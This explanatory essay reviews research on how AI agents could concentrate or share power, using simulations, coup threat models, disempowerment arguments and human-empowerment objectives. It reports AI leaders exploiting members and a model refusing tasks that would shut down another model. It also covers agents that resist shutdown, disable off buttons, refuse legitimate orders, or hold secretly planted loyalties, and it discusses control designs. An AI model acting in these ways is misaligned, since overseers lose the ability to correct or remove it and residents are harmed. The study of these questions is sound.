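Members who cannot outvote a leader may still be able to leave. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) examine when the threat of leaving is enough to keep leaders honest. In their game, an agent that works alone loses 1 per round. Agents can instead form a group under a leader, or "centre", and split that loss equally, but each member other than the leader then loses another 0.6 per round by giving up control. Joining a group of two is worse than working alone, because a member would lose 1.1 (0.5 + 0.6). Joining a group of three is better, because a member would lose about 0.93 (0.33 + 0.6).

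The leader can also exploit a member by taking 0.4 from it in each of the five rounds before members can next leave. Since the game has a 99% chance of continuing after each round, this gains the leader about 1.96. The exploited member then leaves, which raises the leader's share of the cost from then on. In a group of seven, that share rises from 1/7 to 1/6, an expected loss of about 2.26, so a sensible leader doesn't exploit its members. In a group of eight, the expected loss is only about 1.70, so the leader gains by exploiting a member. Everyone bears a smaller share of the cost in a larger group, but the leader also loses less when a member leaves. Members are therefore safe only in groups of seven or fewer, which means 30 agents need at least five groups.

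This calculation assumes that nobody replaces the member who left. If someone new joins after five rounds, the leader of a group of seven loses only about 0.11. Even the leader of a group of three loses only about 0.78, much less than the gain. When replacements arrive this quickly, leaving does not deter exploitation in a group of any size.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations with 30 agents each, all using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Each simulation had 20 periods of five rounds. In five simulations, all the agents started under one leader, and in the other five, each agent started alone. An exploited member had to leave at the end of the period but could later get a chance to return.

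The agents often formed several groups of between three and seven members, but these groups were never stable. They grew to as many as 14 members, exploited their members, lost them and recruited again. Leaders took 92% of the total gain from forming groups when everyone had started alone, and 104% when everyone had started under one leader. In the second case, the other members were left slightly worse off than if they had worked alone.

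Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, the same decisions that Luna had faced. Both almost always volunteered to lead when they could, but as leaders, Sol chose to exploit additional members in 41.8% of cases and Luna in 31.8%. In the cases where only Sol did so, it mostly wrote that new or returning members would make up for any losses, while Luna mostly wrote about the higher costs that would follow. Sol's account of how the game works is more accurate, though a model's explanation may not reveal what caused its decision.

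Residents of a city run by agents would be in a similar position to these members. Threatening to leave would not protect them if the agents could easily attract new residents, or if similar agents ran every other city. Several centres of power would not help much if they all treated people the same way.

### How agents can lead a group without any authority

Agents can also change what a group of people settles on when nobody is in charge. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) formed groups of 24 players and paired them at random in each of 40 rounds. All the players saw the same abstract shape and described it in one sentence. They then saw their partner's sentence, and the more similar the two sentences were, the more they earned. People knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not which ones. The agents all used the same Qwen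 model and were instructed only to earn as many points as possible.

The table shows how likely a person was to meet an agent in any round, how similar the players' sentences were at the end, and which side had moved further towards the other's original way of describing the shape.

| Share of agents | Chance of meeting an agent | Final similarity | Who moved more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.70 | – |
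| 12.5% | 13% | 0.75 | Agents (not significant) |
| 33.3% | 35% | 0.53 | People |
| 50% | 52% | 0.59 | People |
| 75% | 78% | 0.73 | People |

When there were only a few agents, they adapted to the people and seemed to help them agree. With more agents, neither side fully adapted to the other and the group agreed less. When agents were the large majority, the group agreed well again, but on the agents' terms. The shared vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit" when there were three agents, but consisted of words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical" when there were 18.

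People could be expected to adapt in the last group, since almost four out of five of their partners were agents. But in the group that was one-third agents, people still adapted more than the agents did, even though a person was nearly twice as likely to meet another person as an agent. Chen and colleagues explain that the agents started with very similar descriptions and changed them less from round to round. People can converge more easily on what eight agents say when the agents nearly agree than on what sixteen people say when each sees something different. When the researchers used a smaller, less consistent model, agreement recovered and the agents' influence shrank.

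People in the group with 75% agents agreed less with the final description than those in the group with 12.5%. They were also more inclined to think that AI had led the way, although this difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). In the groups with fewer agents, people were less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it. In the 75% group, where people were least satisfied with the result, this reluctance disappeared and even reversed.

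Each share of agents was tried with only one group, and the group with 75% agents had just six people, so the exact turning points may differ elsewhere. The stakes were also low, since people earned money by matching their partners and had no reason to care whether the shape was a rabbit. A council member who cares about a park would probably resist more.

Even so, the agents in this experiment had no power over the agenda and, unlike the advisor in Oberman's model, gave no advice. If a city's budget agents all described parks as "maintenance liabilities", council members who worked with them every day might start to do the same. The council would still have every vote, but its members would compare parks by cost instead of by who uses them.

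### What people do when they can choose

Chen's participants could not avoid the agents, but the players in Zhu and colleagues' bargaining game could choose on every turn whether to use AI help. Between 28% and 38% of players never used it for a proposal, depending on whether the AI served as an advisor, a coach or a delegate. Even in games with a delegate, people's own proposals led to more completed trades than the AI's, 186 compared with 160.

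The case for delegating is also weaker than the main result suggests. The gain for groups with a delegate is no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The groups without AI came from an earlier study, so the researchers did not randomly assign players to have help or not. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and the AI usually took over ten of them to respond. People with an advisor had to read its suggestion and decide in the time left, whereas a delegate simply acted. Some of the delegate's advantage may therefore come from the time limit, and people might use advice better if they had longer to think.

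Delegation did not seem to harm the players who kept control. The trades they proposed themselves created more value for both sides in games with a delegate (3.11 on average) than in games with an advisor (2.68). But these players could take back control on the next turn, and a city that has relied on its agents for years may find that much harder.

People may also exclude AI systems or give them smaller shares. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people play a game in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, at least two players had to agree on how to divide 12 points, and two players could leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human, and nobody could see their own label.

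In mixed groups, players labeled AI earned about 18% less per round than players labeled human, £0.725 against £0.879. The bias appeared in the first proposals. Players labeled human who faced one opponent of each kind offered the human 3.3 points and the AI 2.4. The gap was almost as large when the instructions said the AI was acting for a person, so people who send an AI to bargain for them may get worse deals.

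Outright exclusion was only a small part of the problem. Players labeled as AI were in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for the others. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the earnings gap to worse terms within the agreements, and the gap remained even when all three players signed. The same could happen to people in a government of agents, and an auditor who counted only how often people were in the winning coalition could miss that they always got the smallest share.

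The direction of the bias could also make power-sharing harder. In the points experiment by Wang and colleagues, agents treated a group they believed to be human as fairly as their own. In this study, people gave less to players they believed to be AI, and the gap was larger when most players were labelled human. If AI agents came to expect this from people, they would have a reason to make deals with one another first, or to hide that they were AI. The study included no real agents, so it cannot show how they would respond, and all its players came from one online sample in the United States.

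### From assigned rules to real power

Software enforced the rules in all the simulations, so Rehm's agents could not ignore a vote they lost, and the leaders in *The Delegation Dilemma* could exploit members but not stop them from leaving. Agents that ran a city's banks and police might be able to ignore votes and keep people from leaving. The simulations don't show whether agents would respect a vote they could safely ignore, and power-sharing would depend on that.

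The agents also had little control over who could vote. Rehm's agents could exile a member, but they could not take away its vote while letting it stay in the fishery. Outside experiments, agents would have that option with people, and it might appeal to agents that disliked exile.

Some findings are more likely than others to hold outside the games. A leader who can quickly replace departing members has little reason to fear their leaving, whether that leader is a mayor, a company or a language model. Chen's result may also hold, because it mainly requires agents to resemble one another more than people do, which is likely as long as a few models power most agents. The reluctance to exile a named member is much less reliable. Delaying the removal overcame most of it, and adding a single sentence could change how agents voted on their own exile.

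Researchers could test power-sharing more directly by giving people two of the five votes in Rehm's fishery and letting the agents propose changes to the voting rules. In some games, the agents could also be able to enact a law after losing the vote, so that researchers could see how often they did so. Including an agent that responded as slowly as a person would help too. If the other agents voted to disenfranchise it as often as they did the people, the problem would be speed, and a rule that gave everyone enough time to vote might solve it. More time would not be enough if they voted to disenfranchise only the people.

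## How coordinated agents could concentrate power in a few people

The agents in those experiments mostly governed on their own behalf. A real city's agents would take instructions from somebody, and if they always obeyed, that person might be able to govern without the council, staff or residents. Most people could then lose their part in government even if the agents never sought power themselves.

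### Why rulers have needed other people

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why elites gave other people the vote. Leaders found it easier to raise large armies when they offered soldiers political rights, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Taxpayers also asked for the vote in return for funding wars. By the late nineteenth century, owners of capital in Britain and the United States had come to depend on educated workers, who could bargain for more.

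This account gives less weight to revolution than Acemoglu and Robinson's. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason people got the vote, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not much more likely to be democracies. That is a weak test, since strikes and crowds can threaten a government without guns. But in both accounts, people got the vote when rulers had reason to worry about losing their cooperation.

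Weapons have changed this dependence before. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) give the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it. Iron later armed much more of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Armed drones that need no soldiers could reverse this, although von Knebel notes that they might also become cheap enough for rebels to use.

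Rulers also need officials to carry out their orders. Suppose a mayor loses an election and orders the city's 20 department heads to keep working for her. She needs all of them to obey, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The table shows how her chance of success changes as agents that always obey replace the department heads.

| Who runs the departments | Chance that nobody refuses |
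|---|---|
| 20 people | 12% |
| 10 people, 10 agents | 35% |
| 5 people, 15 agents | 59% |
| 20 agents | 100% |

Real officials watch one another, so one refusal may encourage others or frighten them. Either way, each replacement removes someone who might have refused, even if the mayor who approved it only wanted to save money.

Rulers would probably stop needing some people years before others. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior office staff first, then replace more senior employees until only the executives are left. They think robots will take longer. A mayor might therefore be able to do without clerks and accountants while still needing human police, who would then be the main people able to stop her.

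### Who would hold the power

If agents run a city and its residents have no say, the power may belong to the agents, to the people who command them, or to the company that makes their underlying model. From outside, the three cases could look the same. One way to tell them apart is to see whose decisions change the policy. If the mayor cancels a road and the agents stop building it, she holds the power. If they build it anyway, they have power of their own. If the agents in hundreds of cities start favouring roads after a software update, the power lies with whoever wrote the update.

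Drago and Laine expect successful AI companies to become a "horizontal layer" of the economy, collecting money from every business and government that replaces workers with their systems. Such a company could also influence its customers' decisions. Suppose 500 cities with budgets of $2 billion each use the same model, and an update leads it to move 1% of spending towards computing. Together the cities would move $10 billion, but each council would see only a small change that its agents could justify, and could not discover the pattern from its own accounts. If the company did not intend the change, this could happen without anyone having decided on it.

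If copies of one model replace a city's employees, the model's training could matter more than the character of everyone who used to work there. When all 20 departments run on copies of a model with a 10% chance of refusing the mayor's order, the copies will probably all refuse or all obey. Her chance of success is then about 90%, compared with 12% when 20 people decided separately. But if the developer trains the model to refuse such orders 99% of the time, her chance falls to 1%.

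### How a few people could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy, because the group would need the cooperation of far fewer people. They describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that leader personally. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve their own interests while it appeared to serve its users. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, break into computers or design weapons.

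A secret loyalty would be especially dangerous in coordinated agents. Human plotters have to recruit one another, and anyone they approach may report them. If the agents share a model, one person could place the same loyalty in a city's police drones, its payment system and the agents that audit both.

The argument depends on AI systems being able to take over enough of the jobs that keep a government running, and on those in charge letting them do so without safeguards. The agents need not be misaligned in the usual sense. Control of the police, the army and communications might be enough for a coup, which would not require an automated economy.

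### Why governments might stop investing in people

People could also lose influence without a coup. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. If the money came from AI instead, schools and healthcare would no longer pay for themselves through higher taxes. Drago and Laine call the resulting incentive to neglect people the intelligence curse.

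The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil needs a productive population less. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether AI companies' taxes come to play a role like that of oil revenue in other countries.

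Suppose a government collects 80 units in taxes from residents and 20 from companies. If residents refuse to pay, it loses 80% of its revenue. If AI later raises the companies' payments to 900 and reduces the residents' to 20, the same refusal costs the government about 2% of its revenue. The government is much richer and could afford to be generous, but residents have almost no way to put pressure on it.

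Oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, explain such differences by arguing that rulers who feared an uprising spent more on welfare.

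Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from rulers with advanced AI, because surveillance could reveal most threats early and autonomous weapons could defeat an uprising. They also point out that a ruler who has bought people off can return to repression later. A ruler can also make concessions without sharing power, as Oman's did by giving people healthcare.

The analogy is imperfect because oil states sell to foreign customers, and an AI economy would also need buyers. Drago and Laine reply that states and companies could trade with one another to pursue their own goals, such as territory or settlements on Mars. This is possible but would take time. As long as companies still earned most of their money from ordinary consumers, they would have reason to care whether those consumers had any income.

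### How losses in one area could cause losses in another

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence even if no person or AI system tried to take it from them. The central idea, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues summarise it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that economies, states and cultures have needed human labour, thought and consent, which has kept power from becoming more concentrated.

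People influence companies by working for them and buying from them. As AI takes over the work, people earn less and their purchases matter less. People have also shaped culture by writing stories, choosing which ones to repeat and arguing about what they meant. AI systems could do more of this, and ideas could then spread because they suit those systems, whether or not they are good for people. Governments have reasons to respond to their citizens because they depend on them as officials, soldiers and taxpayers, and these reasons weaken as AI replaces people in each role.

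A loss in one area can make it harder to resist a loss in another. Suppose a city's largest employer replaces its staff with agents. Income from wages falls, so the city comes to rely on taxes from a data centre. When the data centre's operator wants electricity that residents also need, the council gives the operator priority. Residents might object, but they get most of their news from AI assistants, which describe the decision as necessary for growth. Cheaper electricity for the data centre then makes it profitable to replace workers at other companies.

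Human leaders might not keep the power that other people lose. A mayor who overrules her agents may fall behind a neighbouring city whose mayor does not, so she learns not to intervene. Drago and Laine describe a similar process in companies, where boards might eventually replace even chief executives with AI. Rule by a few people could therefore be a step towards government by agents.

The argument explains why people might not stop a process that harms nearly all of them, but it is hard to test. Each link is plausible, but nobody knows how strong any of them is. For instance, if people lost their jobs but kept their influence over courts and elections, the process might stop there.

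### What could keep power spread out

Voters would still have formal power, and established democracies have coped better than others with sudden wealth. Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy and honest officials before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per person.

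This is good evidence that a government can become rich without abandoning its citizens. But oil did not replace Norway's judges, police or tax inspectors, and an election result takes effect only if such people act on it. A democracy that starts to become autocratic is also unlikely to recover. Von Knebel cites a study which found that only about a fifth of such democracies avoid a complete breakdown. Economic development made the decline less likely to begin but did not help once it had begun.

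Governments could also tax and regulate AI companies. Whether companies could escape depends partly on how easily they could move. Von Knebel describes a theory that wealthy people accept democracy more readily when they can take their money elsewhere, because this limits how much voters can tax them. Oil wells cannot move, so their owners have more to fear from elections. Data centres fall somewhere in between, because a government can tax an existing one but the company may build the next one in another country. Heavy taxes on AI would therefore work best if countries agreed on them. Such taxes would also give the owners a stronger motive to weaken the power of the voters who had imposed them.

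Adoption may also be slow. Drago and Laine say that regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical managers could delay it, and they expect physical work to slow the wider transformation of the economy. A delay would give people time to pass laws while they still had influence. But they might not use that time, because if their influence declines slowly, there may never be a good moment to resist.

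How well competing agents would check one another depends on how many of their decisions are independent. Suppose the 20 departments in the mayor's city use models from four companies, and each model independently has a 10% chance of refusing her order. Her chance of success falls from 90% with one model to 66% with four. It was 12% with 20 people, much lower because the four models make only four independent decisions, however many agents the city runs. There might be even fewer if all four companies trained their models on similar data.

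Competition also does little about the intelligence curse. Drago and Laine expect several AI powers to coexist, and they argue that competition forces companies to replace their workers. A state that spends its AI revenue on its citizens could likewise fall behind one that spends it on more AI. Rivalry may stop any one company or state from ruling everybody but still leave each with little reason to listen to ordinary people.

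### What a panel of 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 specialists in AI risk, from 37 countries, how much harm AI could cause by 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks on a list of 24 that they claimed to know about. Of the 272, 127 claimed expertise in loss of human agency, 109 in multi-agent risks and 80 in power centralisation.

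The experts put the chance that power centralisation would cause a catastrophe at 18.0% on average (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) if governments and companies carried on as they were, and at 11% with practical and affordable safeguards. With the same safeguards, they put the chance of a catastrophe at between 5% and 10% each for loss of human agency, which includes handing key decisions to AI systems, and for multi-agent risks, such as conflict, collusion and failures that spread from one agent to the next.

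One expert connected the last two risks, writing that people might lose track of millions of interacting agents but depend on them too much to turn them off. Another worried that people would delegate decisions to the same few tools, giving the companies that own them more influence over society.

The 18% covers more than the chance of dictatorship. A catastrophe could mean the worldwide collapse of democracy, but also more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion, which is a much lower bar. The category also included unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. The results are better evidence of which risks specialists take seriously than of how likely those risks are.

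For nearly all the risks, the experts gave most of the responsibility for prevention to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators. Some of these organisations could themselves gain power if it becomes centralised.

### When agents refuse an order

Agents protect the public when they refuse to help a mayor stay in office illegally, and developers can write such refusals into the rules they train their models to follow. But an agent must first decide who the rightful mayor is. If the election is close and two courts disagree about the result, the agents' decision could settle who governs. Human officials face such choices too, but they can disagree, argue and change their minds one at a time. If every department runs on copies of one model, that model has a veto over the whole city. This comes close to the end state in the RAND model, where one small group decides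 everything.

Agents would also make mistakes. Suppose a city gives its agents 10,000 orders a year, of which 10 are illegitimate, and the agents refuse 95% of the illegitimate orders and 1% of the legitimate ones. They would block nine or ten illegitimate orders and about 100 legitimate ones, so more than nine in ten refusals would be wrong. Without human staff to carry out the wrongly refused orders, the city would be bound by the agents' mistakes.

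One safeguard is to let agents refuse an order but do nothing more to stop it. An agent that locked the mayor out of her office or secretly worked against her would be using power that could just as easily serve its own ends. But a mayor whose agents only refuse can look for a more obedient model. Refusal can also harm residents, who would lose their electricity if the agents running the power grid stopped working for a mayor they considered illegitimate.

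The conflict is sharpest when someone wants to replace the agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown, and a city's agents might similarly decide that a council's lawful vote to replace them was illegitimate. A developer could prevent this by training agents to refuse bad orders but always accept their own shutdown. A would-be tyrant could then shut down the agents that refused and install ones that obeyed. If the agents instead resisted shutdown whenever they judged the person ordering it to be a tyrant, people's safety from tyranny would depend on the agents' judgement, and people might be unable to remove agents that judged badly.

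If the mayor can replace the agents on her own, their refusals offer little protection from her. If she needs the consent of the council and a court, the agents can accept every lawful shutdown and she still can't choose their successors alone. This safeguard works only while the council and the court are independent of both the mayor and the agents, and while she can't get an obedient model elsewhere.

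National policy involves a similar conflict. One way to stop dangerous AI systems is to put all advanced AI under a single government project or an international body. Drago and Laine oppose this because whoever ran the project or body could control most of the economy, and governments rarely give up powers they gain in a crisis. They would rather spread AI widely and build better defences against its misuse. Their approach makes it harder for a few people to command all the agents, but a dangerous model is also harder to shut down once thousands of organisations have copies.

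## Designs meant to give people binding authority

Getting agents to refuse bad orders does not settle who should have final authority when people and agents disagree. Researchers have tried to give people that authority in two ways. One is to train agents to value people's power, so that they have no motive to take it. The other is to build institutions in which a human refusal takes effect regardless of the agents' goals. Both have to work even if the agents act together. People must also be able to understand what they approve, make their own proposals, and take back authority they have handed over.

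### Measuring the power that agents should preserve

To train an agent to preserve people's power, developers need a way to measure it. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv borrowed one from communications engineering. Channel capacity is the most information that a line can carry from sender to receiver. They treated someone's actions as the message and the later state of the world as what arrives:

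empowerment = maximum of [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* given *A*)]

*A* is the action, *S* is the state that follows, and *H* is uncertainty, measured in bits. The difference is how much you learn about that state from knowing the action. The maximum is over all ways of choosing between actions.

Suppose a council can vote for any of four budgets and always gets the one it votes for. Its empowerment is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one of four. If the agents pass the same budget however the council votes, the council's empowerment is zero. It is also zero if the agents pick one of the four at random, since the vote still makes no difference.

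This measure can tell a real vote from a ceremony. But Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that it has no clear connection to people's goals and ignores their mistakes. They start instead from *C*, the chance that a person who pursued a certain goal would reach it, reduced for any delay. The agent does not need to know which goals people actually have, only how they would behave if they had them. A person's power is

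*I* = log₂ (sum of *C*² over all possible goals)

The exponent could be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If only the budgets count as goals and delays do not matter, a council that is certain to get whichever of four budgets it chooses still has 2 bits. If its choice succeeds only half the time, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and the council has 0 bits. A council that is certain to get its choice of two budgets has 1 bit, so it has more power by this measure than the council with four unreliable choices.

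The next step combines everyone's power:

*P* = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−*ξI*))

Powerless people add far more to this sum than very powerful people do, so the agent can raise *P* mainly by helping the weakest. When *ξ* is 1, two residents with 2 bits each give a *P* of 1. If one has 10 bits, a choice among 1,024 outcomes, and the other has only 1 bit, *P* is 0.997, so the agent would slightly prefer the equal arrangement.

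A larger *ξ* protects the weakest people more. Suppose everyone in a city of half a million has 1 bit. With *ξ* at 19, no gain to everyone else, however large, could make up for taking away one resident's last choice.

Finally, the agent looks ahead:

*L* = −log₂ (expected value of [sum over future times of *γ*^*t* · 2^(−*ηP*)]^*ρ*)

Here *γ* makes later times count for less, *η* sets how strongly the agent avoids periods when people have little power, and *ρ* sets how strongly it avoids risk. With *η* at 1 and no discounting, two years with *P* at 2 are better than a year at 0 followed by a year at 10. The agent chooses actions with a higher *L* more often, but it doesn't always choose the one with the highest. Heitzig and Potham designed it this way because the measure will miss some aspects of power, and an agent that maximized *L* might sacrifice them.

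### What such an agent would do

Heitzig and Potham work out how the agent would behave in simple cases, but they run no experiments. The agent would limit how many options it gives people. Someone who picks the right one of two budgets 88% of the time makes more mistakes with a longer list, so the agent would offer about six budgets.

The agent would also check orders before acting on them. Suppose a council gives the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1%. Heitzig and Potham's formula puts the council's chance of getting what it wants, discounted for delay, at 0.891 if the agent obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. The agent would also commit to predictable behaviour where it could, because people can plan better when they know how it will react.

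The same aim gives the agent a reason to resist its own removal, because destroying an agent that makes people more powerful would permanently reduce their power. Heitzig and Potham find that the agent would usually disable a button that destroyed it. It would usually leave a pause button working, unless people were too likely to press either button or relied too heavily on the agent's help. A city that could no longer write a budget without its agents might therefore be unable to pause them. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent assume a small chance that it will one day act at random or against people, which would give it a reason to reduce their dependence on it.

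They list other side effects. The agent might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand.

The measure also works poorly for elections. Suppose half a million residents choose among four budgets. One vote hardly matters, and the model treats other people's votes as unpredictable, so each budget has about a 1/4 chance whatever a given resident does. If only the budgets count as goals, the sum in her power formula is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4. If the agents always pass the same budget, the sum is 1, because that budget is certain. The measure therefore gives her less power in the election than under a budget she cannot change. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could measure the power of groups instead. Together the residents can get any of the four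 budgets, which gives them 2 bits of power, so an agent meant to share power would need to use the group version.

The analysis includes only one AI system. If every agent in a city had this aim, a bloc of them would be less dangerous, because all its members would be trying to preserve the same people's power. But copies of one model would share its errors. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate picture of the world could lead to "wishful thinking". For example, if the agents wrongly believed that residents could appeal against their decisions, they would all overestimate the residents' power.

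### When helping one person disempowers another

A simpler approach is for each agent to increase the power of the person it serves. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects other people. Its simulation had a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a goal square, and a new goal appeared whenever they succeeded.

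Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, which Yang and colleagues measured by how much the user's actions revealed about the state three steps later. Others learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. The bystander counted as disempowered if its empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often each type of assistant disempowered the bystander in 100 random layouts.

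| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander without being told to. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Assistants that could freeze the bystander often did so when it came near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the other kind expected the bystander to move at random and so had less reason to stop it.

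Comparing an assistant with a random one makes some of these cases look worse than they are. A random assistant might free the trapped bystander by accident, so an assistant that merely left the box alone would count as disempowering. Still, the difference between taking power away and failing to help would matter little to a resident whom a city's agents ignored.

An obvious remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In a preliminary test by Yang and colleagues, an assistant designed this way increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals. The assistant also needs to know what each bystander can do, which is hard in a city full of strangers.

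A sum can also rise even when one person loses a lot. If the user goes from 3 bits to 10 and the bystander from 3 to 0, the sum rises from 6 to 10. Heitzig and Potham's *P*, with *ξ* at 1, falls from 2 to almost 0, so their agent would refuse the trade. They left tests of their objective to a later paper.

### Vetoes, reserved decisions and control of the rules

Institutions can protect people even if training fails to give agents the right values. The simplest protection against a bloc of agents is to count people's and agents' votes separately. Suppose a council has 22 people and 78 agents, and a budget needs a majority of each group. The budget needs votes from at least 12 people, even if the agents all vote together or copy themselves until there are 7,000 of them. Because the agents also have a veto, this is full power-sharing.

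A city might reserve some decisions for people, such as setting taxes or approving any contract above $1 million. Agents could avoid the limit by splitting a $10 million project into twenty contracts of $500,000. The rule would have to treat related contracts as one, and a person would have to judge which were related.

None of these rights is secure if agents can vote to abolish them, so people need control over the procedure for changing the rules. They also need to use that control in time. In the experiment by Niranjani and colleagues, agents under imposed rules kept paying into a common pool after it had started to lose money.

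Moon and Boudreaux propose a minimum for human participation, but it also matters who picks the participants. Suppose a panel needs 12 people from a pool of 500, 50 of whom approve whatever the agents suggest. If the agents choose, they can fill the panel from those 50. A random draw would include about one of them on average.

### Agents as lawmakers and people as judges

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) combines several of these protections. Agents write the laws, software carries them out, and people judge what happens. The laws are smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain, which is a public record that no single party controls. Every agent has a human owner who puts up money and can lose it if the agent misbehaves. Ruan and Zhang hope that if most owners keep their own agents in line, the agents will also behave well as a group.

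People write the foundational rules and, in the current version, the rules of procedure. Agents can change neither. Agents legislate only on particular tasks, for example by setting the budget and deadline for a repair. A proposal needs five sponsors. After up to three rounds of debate, the agents rank all the options, and at least 60% of the agents must take part. The option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons passes, unless software finds that it breaks a foundational rule.

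An Override Panel of at least five people can freeze operations, order sanctions and amend the foundational rules, but it cannot pass ordinary laws. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a paper on a closely related design, calls the agents' lawmaking "pro-active" and the human role "reactive". In a city run this way, the panel could stop work on a road but could not order a park built instead. The agents would therefore set most of the agenda, within limits that people had chosen.

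To defend against blocs, the design uses software that compares the agents' rankings and delays a proposal if a suspected bloc holds the deciding votes. Two agents that ranked five options at random would produce the same ranking one time in 120 on average, so five identical rankings would stand out. But a bloc could agree only on its first choice and shuffle the rest, or coordinate only when the stakes were high. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that small or occasional coalitions may escape detection. Copies of one model might also be flagged at every vote without having agreed on anything, and people would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

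The public record makes the agents' laws visible, which is some help to people who have to judge them. Ruan and Zhang measure the share of connections between software services that a person can see, and their design raises it to 100%. But they say that people cannot check all the connections once there are far more than 1,000. If 1,000 services each connect to five others, checking every connection for one minute would take about 83 hours. The record also does not show what happens inside a service.

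Four "clerk" agents register members, run debates, brief the voters on evidence, and turn decisions into code. They have no vote but could influence every law, and the design assumes they are honest. Ruan and Zhang say that nothing in the design would protect people if the panel failed as well and most of the other agents were hostile.

Panel members put up deposits to discourage bribery. With five members, bribing enough of them would cost at least 80% of the value of the project at stake. This might deter a contractor, but not someone who valued control of the city far more than one project. The panel's authority also lasts only as long as the agents need the system that enforces it, so the design does not solve the problem of promises that fail when power shifts. Residents who neither own agents nor fund the system have no formal role unless they sit on the panel.

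AgentCity is a design with no results yet. Ruan and Zhang describe all their claims as hypotheses, and their main experiments were still running when they published. They plan 40 simulations with 200 agents each, plus others with up to 1,000. During each of the 40, they will add five agents that submit identical rankings, which is the easiest kind of bloc to detect. A program with fixed rules will stand in for the human judges, so even good results would not show that real people could do the job.

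### Checks among four kinds of actor

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose checks for a whole society. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor alongside people, the state and companies. A system counts as an actor if others have to plan around its decisions and cannot easily bypass or override them. Counting as an actor does not mean that a system is conscious or should be a legal person.

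Each actor can hold five kinds of power: control over resources, control over information, influence over how people interpret that information, accepted authority, and physical force. Each can also check the others. People can refuse to use an AI system or strike against it. The state can ban it or require a kill switch, and companies can limit its abilities or its training data. AI systems can weaken the state by acting faster than regulators, or weaken people by manipulating their choices. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want governments to monitor these balances and decide in advance what would trigger action.

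The scheme helps people notice power that has nothing to do with votes, but its four actors can overlap. If agents run both the ministry that regulates AI and the companies that build it, AI partly controls the state's check on AI. The agents that monitor the balance of power could also influence when people learn that it has shifted. An auditor would have to find out which checks people could still use without the agents' help.

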